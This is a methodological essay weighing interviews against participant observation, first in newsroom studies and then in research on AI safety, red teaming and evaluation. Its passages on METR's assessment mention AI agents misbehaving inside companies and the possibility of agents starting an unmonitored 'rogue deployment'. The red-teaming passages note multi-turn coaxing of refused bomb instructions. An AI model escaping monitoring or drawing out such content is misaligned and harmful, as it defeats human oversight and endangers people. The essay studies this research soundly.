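Journalists talk readily about objectivity, so Gaye Tuchman's work on it is a good test of what watching adds to asking. *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual* (1972) draws on her newsroom fieldwork to describe what journalists did when they had to be objective by a deadline. They reported conflicting claims, added supporting facts, put contentious words in quotation marks and placed the most important facts first. When an editor asked a reporter how he knew that a dead man had been a "master musician", the reporter pointed out that the obituary later said the man had played with the bandleader John Philip Sousa. The editor accepted this and the phrase stayed.

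Tuchman argued that such procedures protect journalists from critics, superiors and libel suits. A reporter who quotes two politicians contradicting each other can show that the story is balanced without finding out which of them is right. Interviews could have produced the list of procedures, since reporters knew them well. But interviews would have been less likely to show how reporters used the procedures in self-defence, because reporters regarded them as good practice and had little reason to remember a brief exchange about an obituary. An interviewer could have asked about the last time an editor queried a word, but it would have been hard to know to ask that without already suspecting Tuchman's answer.

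Mark Fishman studied local reporters in California for *Manufacturing the News* (1980). Their daily rounds of the courts, police and county offices followed the officials' timetable, so they tended to be present when officials had scheduled something. Reporters also learned from the officials' procedures what counted as an event. They divided a criminal case into arrest, charge, plea, trial and sentence, and looked for news when it passed from one stage to the next. They easily overlooked matters that fitted no official stage, which Fishman called nonevents.

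Any of those reporters could have described the timetable to an interviewer, probably more accurately than Fishman could after a few weeks, but none could have listed what they had failed to notice. Fishman could identify some of it because he was watching the same proceedings. His finding depends on his own judgement, however, since a reporter might answer that he had noticed the matter and thought it trivial. A lab's testing schedule could have a similar effect. If nobody has planned a test for a danger, it may never come up at the release meeting, and the people there would be poorly placed to tell an interviewer about it.

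Herbert Gans warned, in a passage Reese quotes, that a researcher who relies on interviews alone "can get only reports of behavior, but not behavior itself". Reese adds that the problem is acute in journalism because journalists often cite high ideals while following routines. In *Deciding What's News*, Gans found that journalists favoured sources who were easy to reach, had proved useful before and could quickly supply what they needed. He compared the relationship to a dance in which the sources usually lead.

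Gans established part of this finding by counting news stories, without needing interviews or observation. The counts showed that well-known people, many of them officials, dominated the coverage. Interviews could have added that deadlines limit whom reporters call, which journalists freely admit. Observation helped him compare, day after day, the reasons journalists gave for choosing stories with the choices they made. He also found that they knew surprisingly little about their audience, although an interviewer who asked whom they wrote for might have heard a good deal about readers and viewers.

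A confession by David Manning White, an early researcher on news editing, supports the suspicion. *The Roots of a Sociology of News* (Reese and Ballinger, 2001) draws on letters in which White recalled editing a newspaper in Peoria, Illinois, in the summer of 1947. His managing editor noticed that the columns of the arch-conservative Westbrook Pegler were getting shorter and asked why. White replied that he was cutting passages that would offend readers, and pointed to a line about the Catholic Church. He later recognised that his own liberal politics had affected the cuts. The managing editor could tell from the columns' length that something was happening, but asking got him only the acceptable reason, and the fuller explanation came from White himself decades later.

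White's study of a Peoria editor he called "Mr. Gates" shows that even reasons written down at the time can miss a pattern. For a week the editor recorded why he rejected stories from the news agencies, often citing a lack of space. Later researchers compared the stories he received with those he printed and found that the mix of topics was largely the same. He had explained individual choices, and the pattern became visible only through that comparison.

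### An unwritten policy that interviews uncovered

Interviews produced one of the best-known findings about newsrooms before any of the 1970s observers published. In *Social Control in the Newsroom*, Breed (1955) wanted to know how publishers got reporters to follow a political line that many reporters disliked, even though journalistic ethics kept publishers from openly ordering it. He interviewed about 120 journalists, most of them in the northeastern United States, at newspapers that sold between 10,000 and 100,000 copies a day. He compared the views of 72 staff with their paper's line and found that 42 were more liberal and three were more conservative.

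Breed used "policy" to mean a newspaper's consistent leaning on certain issues. Papers expressed it through what they left out, featured or buried, and rarely through outright falsehood. Reporters repeatedly told him that nobody had ever instructed them to slant a story, yet all but the newest knew the policy and said they had learned it "by osmosis".

Breed worked out what that phrase meant in practice by collecting incidents. Reporters read their own paper and imitated it, noticed what editors crossed out, and gossiped about their bosses. One had been following preparations for a strike until his boss remarked on it. He "took the hint", and the paper covered the strike less. Another wrote a series about resort hotels that discriminated against Jews. His boss called him in, and the series never appeared.

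Breed used such accounts to identify six reasons why reporters conformed to policy. They feared punishment, although it was rare (one editor had fired two men in 12 years). They felt grateful to older colleagues, wanted promotion, had no rival group to support them and enjoyed the work. They also cared so much about getting the news that they had little energy left to argue about fairness. The interviews also revealed ways around policy. A reporter could give a forbidden story to a friend at another paper, then tell his own editor that it was now too big to ignore.

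Observation might have served Breed less well, at least over a few weeks. When reporters and editors met to discuss stories, they talked about whether the information was reliable and which angle to take, and seldom mentioned policy. The reporters knew what to avoid because they remembered earlier incidents. A new observer would have seen friendly discussions of the news and might have mistaken the absence of conflict for agreement. The same could happen in a lab where staff have learned which objections are useless and no longer raise them.

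Unlike Tuchman and Fishman, Breed studied an unwritten policy that reporters knew about and had little reason to hide from a sympathetic stranger. Interviews work well in those conditions, but less well for habits that people do not recognise as habits, or for conduct that interviewees would themselves have to defend.

Reese and Ballinger recount that Breed had himself been a reporter on the *Oakland Post-Enquirer*, one of William Randolph Hearst's newspapers. An older colleague advised him to begin a report on a patriotic event with bands playing and flags flying, and the next year Breed gave a younger reporter the same advice. He and his colleagues also mocked the paper's policy by exaggerating it in print. He said that these experiences helped him look for similar material in his interviews, so his study is better evidence for interviews by someone who has done the job than for interviews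 without participation.

Breed had worked as a journalist but still overlooked some of what journalists do. Anyone who watches journalists will notice that they read newspapers whenever they have nothing else to do. Breed had presumably seen this every working day, but in a companion article about how newspapers come to resemble one another, he admits that it entered his investigation only through an early interview with an editor in Michigan (Breed, 1955).

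### What can go wrong with observation

Observation has its own sources of error. The best known is reactivity, in which people behave differently because they are being watched. Jorgensen expects it to be smaller when the researcher joins in ordinary life than in an experiment. Time also reduces it. Jerolmack and Khan cite Sudhir Venkatesh, who realised after a long stay in a public housing project that people had put on an act for him at first. They became more open once they saw his research as a hustle like their own, and they traded him information for favours. His usefulness to them improved his access and made him less of an outsider.

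People at work also have reason to behave normally because they have to satisfy colleagues and managers who will still be there after the observer leaves. They cannot stage a false meeting every week, though they could have the real discussion beforehand, out of the observer's hearing.

Observers also choose what to write down, and readers rarely see the notes. Jerolmack and Khan praise Alice Goffman's research on young black men in Philadelphia, many of whom had warrants out for their arrest. A man she calls Mike said that he had missed Parents' Day at his son's school because the police might arrest him there. But after paying the school fees he owed, he attended a parent–teacher meeting. Goffman inferred that the warrant had given him a respectable excuse for staying away when he couldn't pay. The interpretation is persuasive, and an interviewer who heard only the excuse could not have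 reached it. But outsiders cannot check it against her fieldnotes, which she later said she had destroyed to protect the people she wrote about.

The lawyer Steven Lubet criticised such practices in a 2017 book, *Interrogating Ethnography*, and suggested how ethnographers could be more rigorous. In Social Science Space's *Parsing Fact and Perception in Ethnography*, he reports that Jerolmack and two colleagues spend almost a whole section of a 2021 article responding to him. Becker (1958) had already offered a partial remedy in *Problems of Inference and Proof*, which uses the medical-school study to explain how observers can weigh their evidence. Becker says they should record whether someone volunteered a remark or was answering the observer's question, and whether colleagues were present. They should also count the cases for and against a conclusion, so that readers can see whether it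 rests on many incidents or a few striking ones.

The third objection is that one site may be unusual. Breed found five of his six reasons for conformity at every newspaper he studied, but respect for editors and older colleagues varied, and staff resisted policy more where that respect was low. An observer at a single paper could have described all six reasons without discovering which one explained the difference in resistance. There are few frontier labs, so studies of two or three would cover a large part of the field. But each company has many teams, and its safety staff may work differently from the people who build its products.

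### Developers who misjudged their own speed

AI research has produced an unusually clear example of inaccurate self-reports. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers. They worked on 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, in large open-source projects that they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task had taken.

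Tasks took the developers 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. Before starting, they expected AI to reduce their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20 per cent.

That figure is now out of date as a measure of what AI does for programmers. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and published its first results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4 per cent less, though neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

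METR's 2025 trial shows that skilled people can misjudge their own recent work even when they have no obvious reason to mislead anyone, but it is weaker evidence for participant observation. Each developer did each task once, either with AI or without it, so neither the developer nor an ethnographer at the next desk could have seen how long the same task would have taken the other way. The trial exposed the error by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI and timing them, although the screen recordings helped METR see where the time went.

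METR raised a similar doubt about a survey inside a frontier lab. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its model Claude Opus 4.6, and any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. It based this partly on a survey of its staff about their use of the model. In a review published in May 2026, METR judged that the results were of little use for judging the overall level of risk, because too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

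The reviewers also found that Anthropic had counted one person's blank answer as a "no" in its summary. They recommended a larger sample, different framing, finer answer options, and other kinds of evidence that might give earlier warning of progress. METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed had it seen only the original report.

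Both cases concern judgements of productivity rather than accounts of safety decisions. A developer who estimates the time AI saved has to imagine working without it. An employee who describes a release meeting has to remember who said what, and may want to protect a colleague, the company or herself. Her account could be more or less accurate than the developers' estimates, and an interviewer cannot use the 2025 figures to decide how far to discount it. To find out how accurate such accounts are, a researcher would need a record of a release meeting made at the time, and would have to interview the attendees some months later, before they had seen the record.

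## What interview studies of AI safety work have found

Several recent studies of AI safety work rely on interviews. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people about red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find out how it fails. The team gave two reasons for not observing the work instead. First, companies keep red teaming confidential, and academics usually do the same until they publish, so the team saw few opportunities to watch it. Second, the team argued that observers learn less than interviewers about why people make their choices. The second reason is weaker, because observers can also ask people for their reasons, as newsroom researchers did throughout the day.

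### Red teamers and people who build AI for the police

All 22 interviewees had built or used datasets of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The researchers looked for interviewees on two websites where people share AI datasets and code. They then invited 76 people, starting with those whose work others had downloaded or cited most. Only three of the 16 people from industry agreed to take part, compared with 19 of the other 60. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students, and one was still at high school. Because the researchers started from public datasets and papers, they were unlikely to find anyone whose company keeps their red teaming private.

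Before each interview, the interviewers read the participant's papers and dataset descriptions so they could ask about particular choices and get fewer idealised answers. This helped them learn the reasons behind those choices. One participant had filled a dataset mainly with requests for illegal advice because he considered fake news about celebrities less serious. Another had removed about 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used test set, because he disagreed with their labels. People who reused a dataset generally adopted its definition of harm and rarely questioned it. Nineteen of the 22 participants worked with single prompts, although some pointed out that a model may refuse a direct request for bomb-making instructions and then supply them over a longer conversation. None had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science.

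Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, asked more about employers. They interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI systems by attacking them, moderated the systems' output or managed such work. They organised the results by adapting a framework from media scholars that explains what shapes media content, from individual workers to society as a whole. Many of the participants worked on products for shopping, fashion, social media or psychological therapy, which is quite different from testing a frontier model.

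Red teaming in these organisations was often done late and by junior staff. Eleven participants described red teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described it beginning just before release. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the "blue team", which defends the system. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Some testers worked mainly from lists. An outside expert on a government chatbot, for example, received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. An engineer at an e-commerce company said that her employer aimed to be the second least compliant firm in its industry, because regulators would pursue only the worst.

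*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) tested whether something other than a focus on profit could explain why safety work suffers, by studying a field where most people share a moral purpose. The study interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for detecting human trafficking and supporting its victims. They came from police forces, companies, research and organisations that help survivors.

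Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that people's profession and employer influence which problems they recognise as ethical. For example, some systems look for signs of trafficking in escort advertisements, but the same features also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. Choosing which features to count affects whom the police suspect, even though it looks like a technical decision about data. Even after someone recognises such a problem, colleagues may narrow it or put it off, so that the finished system never reflects it. If the same is true in a frontier lab, people may raise no objection to a test because they see only a technical choice, so an outsider should not assume that somebody suppressed an objection.

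### How close the samples come to frontier labs

*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is one of two studies that interviewed people in industry about evaluations. In it, five developers of safety benchmarks, which are standardised tests with a fixed set of prompts and a scoring method, described how they thought people used their work, though they often did not know whether anyone used it. The participants in industry said their own companies relied on internal tests, red teaming, user logs and user feedback rather than safety benchmarks. One suspected that companies publish safety benchmarks partly for public relations.

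Five people are too few to show how common this is, but if they are typical, the published benchmark scores that outsiders study come from tests that have little to do with companies' decisions. The interviewers also asked participants how they would update a benchmark as the meaning of a harm changed over time. Participants who had never faced that problem were given a hypothetical scenario, so some answers describe what people think they would do.

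For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) conducted ten interviews and reviewed 186 reports that developers had published with their models, along with 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored how fully these documents covered topics such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, on a scale from 0 to 3. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact had also declined. Meta, for instance, described its bias tests in some detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the latest release in the study.

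Interviewees suggested possible reasons. A model designer at one company said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate. An evaluation developer at another company thought firms had stopped reporting environmental impacts because they did not want to look bad. The model designer also said companies often run such evaluations only if doing so helps sell the product, affects business results or satisfies a regulator.

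The decline is well established from the documents, but the explanations for it are less certain. According to the interview guide, interviewers showed participants charts of the trends and then asked why they thought these were occurring. That question invites participants to explain the whole industry, including companies where they have never worked. The remark about playing down bias is better evidence than the one about environmental costs because the speaker said "we".

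*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) included more people from frontier labs than any other interview study. Of the 182 researchers invited, 25 agreed to an interview, including seven who worked at frontier companies and four who had left one. The main subject was whether AI will soon automate AI research, but the interviewers also asked whether companies would release models that could do this. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models for internal use and a fifth expected public release. Interviewees mentioned competitors, scarce computing power and security as reasons to hold a model back, and the need for revenue and investment as the main reason to release it.

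These are forecasts by well-informed people, several of whom were describing industry pressures in general, rather than accounts of decisions they helped to make. The study comes closest to life inside a lab when participants describe the conversations there. One researcher at a frontier company said that its leaders raised worries about AI improving itself and encouraged staff to think about them. He may well be right, but leaders who encourage such discussion could still decide either way about a release.

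Two further studies cover related work, though neither was designed to study frontier labs. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) draws on 12 interviews about how to interpret test results, some of them with people who test AI for a government agency. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) draws on interviews with 19 people who evaluate products built on language models, at organisations ranging from startups to Fortune 500 companies.

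| Study | Interviews | Length | How the researchers found people | Participants from frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | 22 | 40–60 minutes | Searches for public datasets and papers | None named; three from industry |
| Ren and colleagues | 17 | 46 minutes on average | Professional and social networks, then referrals | None named; about half inside Chinese technology companies |
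| Do-Ngoc and Carmel | 14 | 30–90 minutes | Contacts, desk research and referrals | None named |
| Li and colleagues | 5 | About an hour | Professional networks and social media | None named; four from industry |
| Reuel and colleagues | 10 | 45–90 minutes | The researchers' contacts, then referrals | None named; five from companies |
| Field and colleagues | 25 | 40–60 minutes | Published papers, workshops, contacts and referrals | Seven current and four former research scientists |

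None of these six studies identifies a participant as someone who runs safety evaluations or helps decide on releases at a frontier lab. The researchers promised anonymity and mostly described employers in general terms, so some participants may have held such roles. Li and colleagues could have interviewed as many as four such people, Reuel and colleagues five, and Field and colleagues 11. But readers have no way to tell, so they cannot treat any of these samples as evidence about how frontier labs make release decisions.

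### What four companies told METR

Researchers can also question the company itself. In February 2026 METR began a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It examined whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without human knowledge or permission. A few months earlier, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) had described a plan to assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, partly from information that METR would request.

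According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies supplied non-public information about what their best internal models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that companies privately reported incidents in which agents had misbehaved, described their monitoring systems, and stated that they had not intentionally trained their models' written reasoning to look legible. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it hard to shut down.

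These answers are structured self-reports, since METR chose the topics. The report's summary identifies the respondents only by employer, not by role. Their roles matter because an engineer who maintains a monitoring system and a lawyer who has read about it could answer the same question differently, and only the engineer would know how often colleagues switch it off.

METR could check some of what the companies told it, because they also gave it access to the models, including their unedited reasoning, and it could test what the models were able to do. One of its researchers had spent several weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company. It is much harder for an outsider to check a company's statement about what it intended when it trained a model.

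Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and could have details removed or made anonymous. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies had no right to approve the report itself, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes in response. Any company could have left without explanation before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company began the process and dropped out.

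METR is unusually open about how its need for good relations with the companies affected the text. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices may be reasonable for a risk assessment, but differences between companies would be among the most useful findings in a study of how companies make decisions.

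Unlike METR, which learned more than it could publish, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, planned to publish every response to its questionnaire in full, so it told companies not to include confidential information. An earlier version of the questionnaire let companies tick statements about emergencies, such as having held at least one full live drill in the past 12 months. Outsiders can read every answer and compare companies directly, but a company that knows its answers will be published has little reason to tick anything embarrassing.

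Questions work better when the person asking can check the answers against documents. METR found a blank survey answer counted as a "no" when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. For that review it had the published text, five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's responses to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026).

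### Where interviews are strong

Interviews give good evidence of what people mean by the words they use, which is useful for a term like red teaming. Twenty of the 22 people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed thought of red teaming as searching an enormous number of possible prompts for the ones that make a model fail. The other two thought of it as detecting predefined kinds of bad content. In the Chinese study, one contractor described his job as imitating hackers, while a risk expert compared red teaming to content moderation. When a company writes in a system card that it "red-teamed" a model, it could therefore mean quite different kinds of work. An observer in one company would learn thoroughly what people there mean by the term, but might never discover the other meanings.

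Interviews can also reveal disagreements about what good work is. In the study by Li and colleagues, some benchmark developers considered it a defect when experts could not agree on whether an answer was harmful, and one had organised repeated training sessions and rounds of labelling to reduce the disagreement. Others thought that people really do differ about harm and that a test should reflect this. Developers can easily explain either position in an hour, and an interviewer can ask the same question of people who have never met.

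People are also usually the best source on their own reasons, though they can be wrong. Nobody could have worked out from the finished dataset why its author preferred illegal advice to celebrity rumours. The engineer at the e-commerce company would probably not have explained its regulatory strategy so bluntly to a researcher her managers had brought into the office.

Interviews also let a researcher compare many employers. The 17 interviews in China covered technology companies, contractors, universities and government projects. Do-Ngoc and Carmel needed this breadth to learn whether police officers and people who support survivors notice different problems in the same kind of system. A study of frontier labs could use the same breadth to find out whether safety staff at several companies face the same difficulty or only those at one company do.

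Interviewers can ask about past decisions and find people who have since resigned. Field and colleagues interviewed four former and seven current frontier-lab researchers, and the former researchers had more mixed opinions on how clear the path to automated AI research was. With so few people, the difference may be chance, or doubters may be more likely to leave. Still, an observer inside a lab would have met only the people who stayed. Former staff also have less to fear from a manager, though they may still have confidentiality agreements, company shares or a grievance.

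### What they suggest about conflict

Interviews can indicate how disputes over safety end, but this evidence depends much more on who is talking. The most striking examples come from two contractors in the study by Ren and colleagues. One said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. The other had helped attack weather-prediction software. His team got into the system and could pause its sensors, which exposed a weakness in the basic design that the defenders could not fix. He said managers at first thought the team's fake disaster reports might be good publicity, but later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

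Both stories are believable and fit what other participants said about late testing, because a serious fault is most expensive to fix when a product is nearly finished. But they come from the people who lost the argument. A manager might say that the test had already achieved its purpose, or that pausing live sensors was dangerous. The two men may even have been describing the same project, since both worked for outside red-teaming firms and mentioned AI weather warnings, and the researchers found some participants through referrals. If so, the study contains one clear case of managers wanting the defenders to win, described by two colleagues.

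A researcher could strengthen such evidence without observing the lab, by interviewing the manager or asking to see the order that stopped the attacks. The researcher could also ask both sides about a dispute that the red team won, because participants may not think to mention a fault that engineers quietly fixed.

### What they cannot show alone

In his account of the weather project, the contractor refers to "leadership" and "various leaders" but does not say which of them gave the order or whether any disagreed. He may not have known, because orders often reach a red team through several people. Researchers also anonymize interviews to protect the people who speak to them, removing names, job titles and company details that readers would often need to work out who had the authority to decide.

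Omissions are even harder to uncover in interviews. Reuel and colleagues' interview guide included a good question about whether the company had run evaluations that it did not report, and if so, why, but interviewers could skip that part of the guide. Even a willing participant could mention only the tests she knew about and felt free to discuss. The guide for *Audit Cards* (2025), a study of how evaluators report their work, includes a question that might reveal more: whether evaluation developers consider the limits of their process and where, if anywhere, they record that thinking. The answer could lead a researcher to a document written before anyone knew how the release would turn out.

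Interviews are probably least reliable about when people effectively made a decision. The contractor whose boss hinted at letting the defenders win dated the hint to the fifth day, but he also said the pressure had been building from the start. His managers might have settled the outcome when they set the launch date, or when they gave the red team a few days at the end of the project. Most of the red teamers in China joined after the software existed, so they could not have told an interviewer what happened at earlier meetings. An observer who sat with the red team would have missed those meetings too.

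## Participant observation already done in AI teams

A few researchers have attended early meetings where small teams decided what an AI system was for, what counted as good performance and who would judge it. Red teamers miss this kind of meeting. The teams were at a university, a non-governmental organisation and several companies, none of them a frontier lab.

### Developers who left things out

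The anthropologist Diana Forsythe did fieldwork in the 1980s and 1990s among AI developers who were building expert systems, programs meant to reproduce the judgement of a specialist such as a doctor. According to a course paper on her research published by MIT OpenCourseWare, she criticised the developers for interviewing specialists about what they knew without checking the answers by watching them work. She also criticised them for usually consulting only one specialist and assuming that this person's knowledge represented the whole field.

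Developers said the resulting systems would "fall off the knowledge cliff" when a real situation went beyond what the specialist had told them. They regarded this as a technical problem. In *The Construction of Work in Artificial Intelligence* (1993), Forsythe argues that it also came from assumptions they did not know they were making. She found that developers systematically left things out when they described their own work, and that they counted only some of what they did as work. They were similarly selective when they asked specialists about their work.

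Forsythe had to watch the work, as well as hear it described, to notice those omissions. Her extended fieldwork meets the standard for length of stay, but some of her results took years to appear. *Studying Those Who Study Us*, her collected essays, includes major pieces that were unpublished when she died in 1997.

### Deciding what a model should predict

Before data scientists can build a model, someone has to turn a business aim into something the model can predict. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of an employer who wants good sales staff. Because "good" is hard to measure, the employer may settle for predicting sales figures. That choice can make the model unfair if, for instance, the measure is less accurate for some groups of applicants than for others.

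Passi and Barocas studied how people make such choices through six months of fieldwork, during which one of them worked as a data scientist in a corporate team. The study produced more than 400 pages of notes and over 50 interviews, and the article follows a project on car loans. They found that people kept renegotiating the definition of the problem, although practical guides treat defining it mainly as an opening conversation between managers and analysts. People rarely discussed explicitly whether the definition was fair. Someone who received only the finished model could test its predictions for bias, but would not know what other definitions the team had considered.

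The researcher also helped make the decisions under study. *Trust in Data Science* (2020), which appears to describe the same fieldwork under another pseudonym, reports a team of eight to eleven people, including the researcher. Employees could agree to appear in the fieldnotes but refuse an interview, and these consent terms would suit a frontier lab well.

### How three developers judged a chatbot

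The study closest to a lab's evaluation work is Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*. From June to August 2025, Annalisa Szymanski joined three developers at a private American university who were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The developers knew that Szymanski, who attended their daily meetings and could read all their Slack channels, emails and shared documents, was studying them. Szymanski wrote up notes the same day under headings such as "Decision Points" and "Rationales", and offered views when relevant but did not take charge of any part of the product. The study also used draft scoring criteria, chatbot answers, test results, and interviews with the developers and teaching experts near the end of the 12 weeks.

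The team first needed examples of good advice. It hoped to record real consultations at the university's teaching centre, but learned that recording could change the conversations and deter lecturers, another case of reactivity. The team staged four conversations instead, but the transcripts were too few and too messy. It then built a program that simulated a lecturer and paid 18 experts to type replies to it. This produced more than 130 dialogues, still too few for training, so the team used them as models for synthetic dialogues, expanding the set to 1,000. The team lacked time to evaluate the synthetic dialogues directly and assessed only the answers of the chatbot it had trained on them.

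The developers also needed a way to score those answers. They drafted criteria from online advice, decided these were too general, and held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts, to improve them. A second language model would then score the answers against the criteria, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. The experts could not immediately see how a change of wording affected the scores, and they made only minor edits.

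The team next asked experts to score answers themselves, so that it could compare the automated judge's scores with theirs. The experts had to read whole conversations and justify each rating, which proved too tedious. The developers took over the scoring because they thought the workshops had given them a fair idea of how an expert would score. They then tried different instructions for the automated judge until its rankings came closer to the experts' and their own. They also compared their chatbot with a standard GPT model. The technical lead said that if most scores on a criterion were perfect, "maybe that criterion is not important", and the team tried another that might separate the two models.

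Each step made sense for three people short of time. But developers' ratings ended up partly replacing experts' ratings in a check meant to show whether the automated judge agreed with experts. Someone briefly describing the finished method could truthfully say that experts had helped write the criteria without mentioning this substitution.

Interviews might have uncovered some of this, since any of the developers could have explained a single step. Being there let Szymanski record the order of the steps as they happened and base interview questions on them. In the workshops, Szymanski also saw that experts often confused judging the chatbot with judging the criteria. However, the observation totaled only 70.8 hours, or about six a week. That is nearly nine eight-hour days, about a third of the average observation time that Shin and Miller calculated for newsroom articles.

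### Employees who study their own company

Simon Jarvers studied a start-up where he already worked as AI governance officer, so he did not have to negotiate access as an outsider. The start-up has about ten people in development and related roles and makes AI tools for industrial training. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes the method as insider action research, in which a member of an organisation tries to solve a problem there and studies the attempt.

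The problem was how to get developers to take the requirements of the EU AI Act seriously. The company's products were not high-risk under the law, but its leaders wanted to prepare. Jarvers reduced the relevant articles to 14 requirements, and in November 2025 eight colleagues discussed how to meet them and ranked the ideas. The workshop lasted 90 minutes, the most time the leadership would pay for. The researchers then followed the results for eight weeks.

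During the workshop, developers charted the ideas by expected impact and effort. The researchers noticed afterwards that the ideas rated high-impact tended to help users or the developers themselves. Logging, for example, would help developers trace faults, and they already wanted a tool for it. They put technical documentation and formal risk management, which mainly served auditors and regulators, in the low-impact, high-effort part of the chart, labelled "Money Pit". Developers at a frontier lab may have similar priorities, and if so, they would take more care over tests that help them improve a model than over evidence meant for outsiders.

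Jarvers had a professional stake in the outcome, so the study included several precautions. An outside researcher helped run the workshop and took independent notes on group dynamics and resistance. Orestis Papakyriakopoulos, who had no connection with the company, reviewed the work with Jarvers every week. The company read the manuscript only to check for confidential information and could not edit the findings or prevent their publication.

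Colleagues could withhold their data without consequences for their jobs, but their survey answers could not be fully anonymous. One colleague wrote afterwards that governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil". This is weak evidence, because the colleague knew the governance officer would probably read it. The low rating for risk management is more convincing, because a governance officer would not want to hear it.

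An employee's position can also make fieldwork harder. Rheams (2024) used participant observation at the software company Atlassian to learn how an AI assistant might fit into the work of customer-support engineers. The ethnography was more difficult because people saw AI as a threat to support jobs and because Rheams was an employee who advised senior leadership. *Observers Observed* (2023), an essay on ethnographers in Silicon Valley, points out that in-house teams may have no say over what a company releases, and that the company can use them to rubber-stamp its products.

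### Ethnographic audit trails

Aircraft engineers and programmers keep audit trails, which are step-by-step records of how they built a system. *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (Wu, 2024) proposes adding an "ethnographic audit trail", which a social scientist or ethicist would keep while working alongside the developers. It would record in date order what choices the team faced, who influenced each choice and why the team made it, so that auditors could consult the record later. Wu argues that ethics audits now usually begin after developers have finished and rely on test scores, interviews and official documents, which seldom mention the options that a team rejected.

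The proposal grew out of fieldwork from October to December 2023 at a Swiss-Maltese organisation that trains diplomats. Its AI lab in Belgrade was building a system to summarise international conferences. Wu worked for the organisation as a paid intern, visited Belgrade twice and joined meetings online.

Wu found that the lab's idea of a good summary came from a handful of people. A linguist taught the developers to treat a conference session as questions and answers, and a debater broke the answers into key points and supporting facts. A colleague who had reported on the same annual event for years only wanted to know what was new. Wu drew flowcharts of how panel discussions usually go, based on the few he had attended, and wrote a script that told the model what to extract. The code would keep these instructions but not record that some came from a debater and others from an intern.

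Wu also watched the lab's manager worry that the system's chatbot might find a remark by Donald Trump in the transcripts without identifying whether he was president at the time, and so present a private opinion as American policy. Wu regards this as an ethical problem because it could mislead users, but the manager discussed it only as a performance problem. An interviewer who asked him about ethical problems might never have heard about it.

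Wu concludes from such cases that every design decision is both technical and ethical. If that is true, the ethnographer has no obvious way to choose which of the many daily decisions to write down. Wu concedes that nobody has tested the method and that the ethnographer would need enough technical experience to recognise important changes. He also wants the ethnographer to encourage developers to discuss ethics, which may improve the product but would change the behaviour the trail is supposed to document.

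Access is the other difficulty. Wu noticed that the more programming a researcher can do, the more the lab trusts them and shows them, which he calls a "skill-to-access" ratio. *Through the Praxis Lens*, which discusses Wu's proposal alongside Florian Jaton's earlier study of an AI lab, says competition and secrecy keep developers' practices out of view.

### The studies against the seven standards

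| Standard | Passi and Barocas | Wu | Szymanski and colleagues | Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | Met: six months | Partly: three months | Partly: 12 weeks, few hours | Partly: long employment, brief study |
| Presence at unplanned events | Probably, as a working team member | Partly: two visits and online meetings | Met | Partly, through the job |
| Free choice of whom to watch | Unclear | Partly: depended on coding skill | Met within the team | Not met: settled with the chief technology officer |
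| Notes the observer keeps | Met | Partly: notes, but not most technical material | Met | Met, with an outsider's notes as well |
| Protection of informants | Met | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Freedom to publish | Unclear | Largely met: independent thesis research | Unclear | Met |
| Comparison between sites | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |

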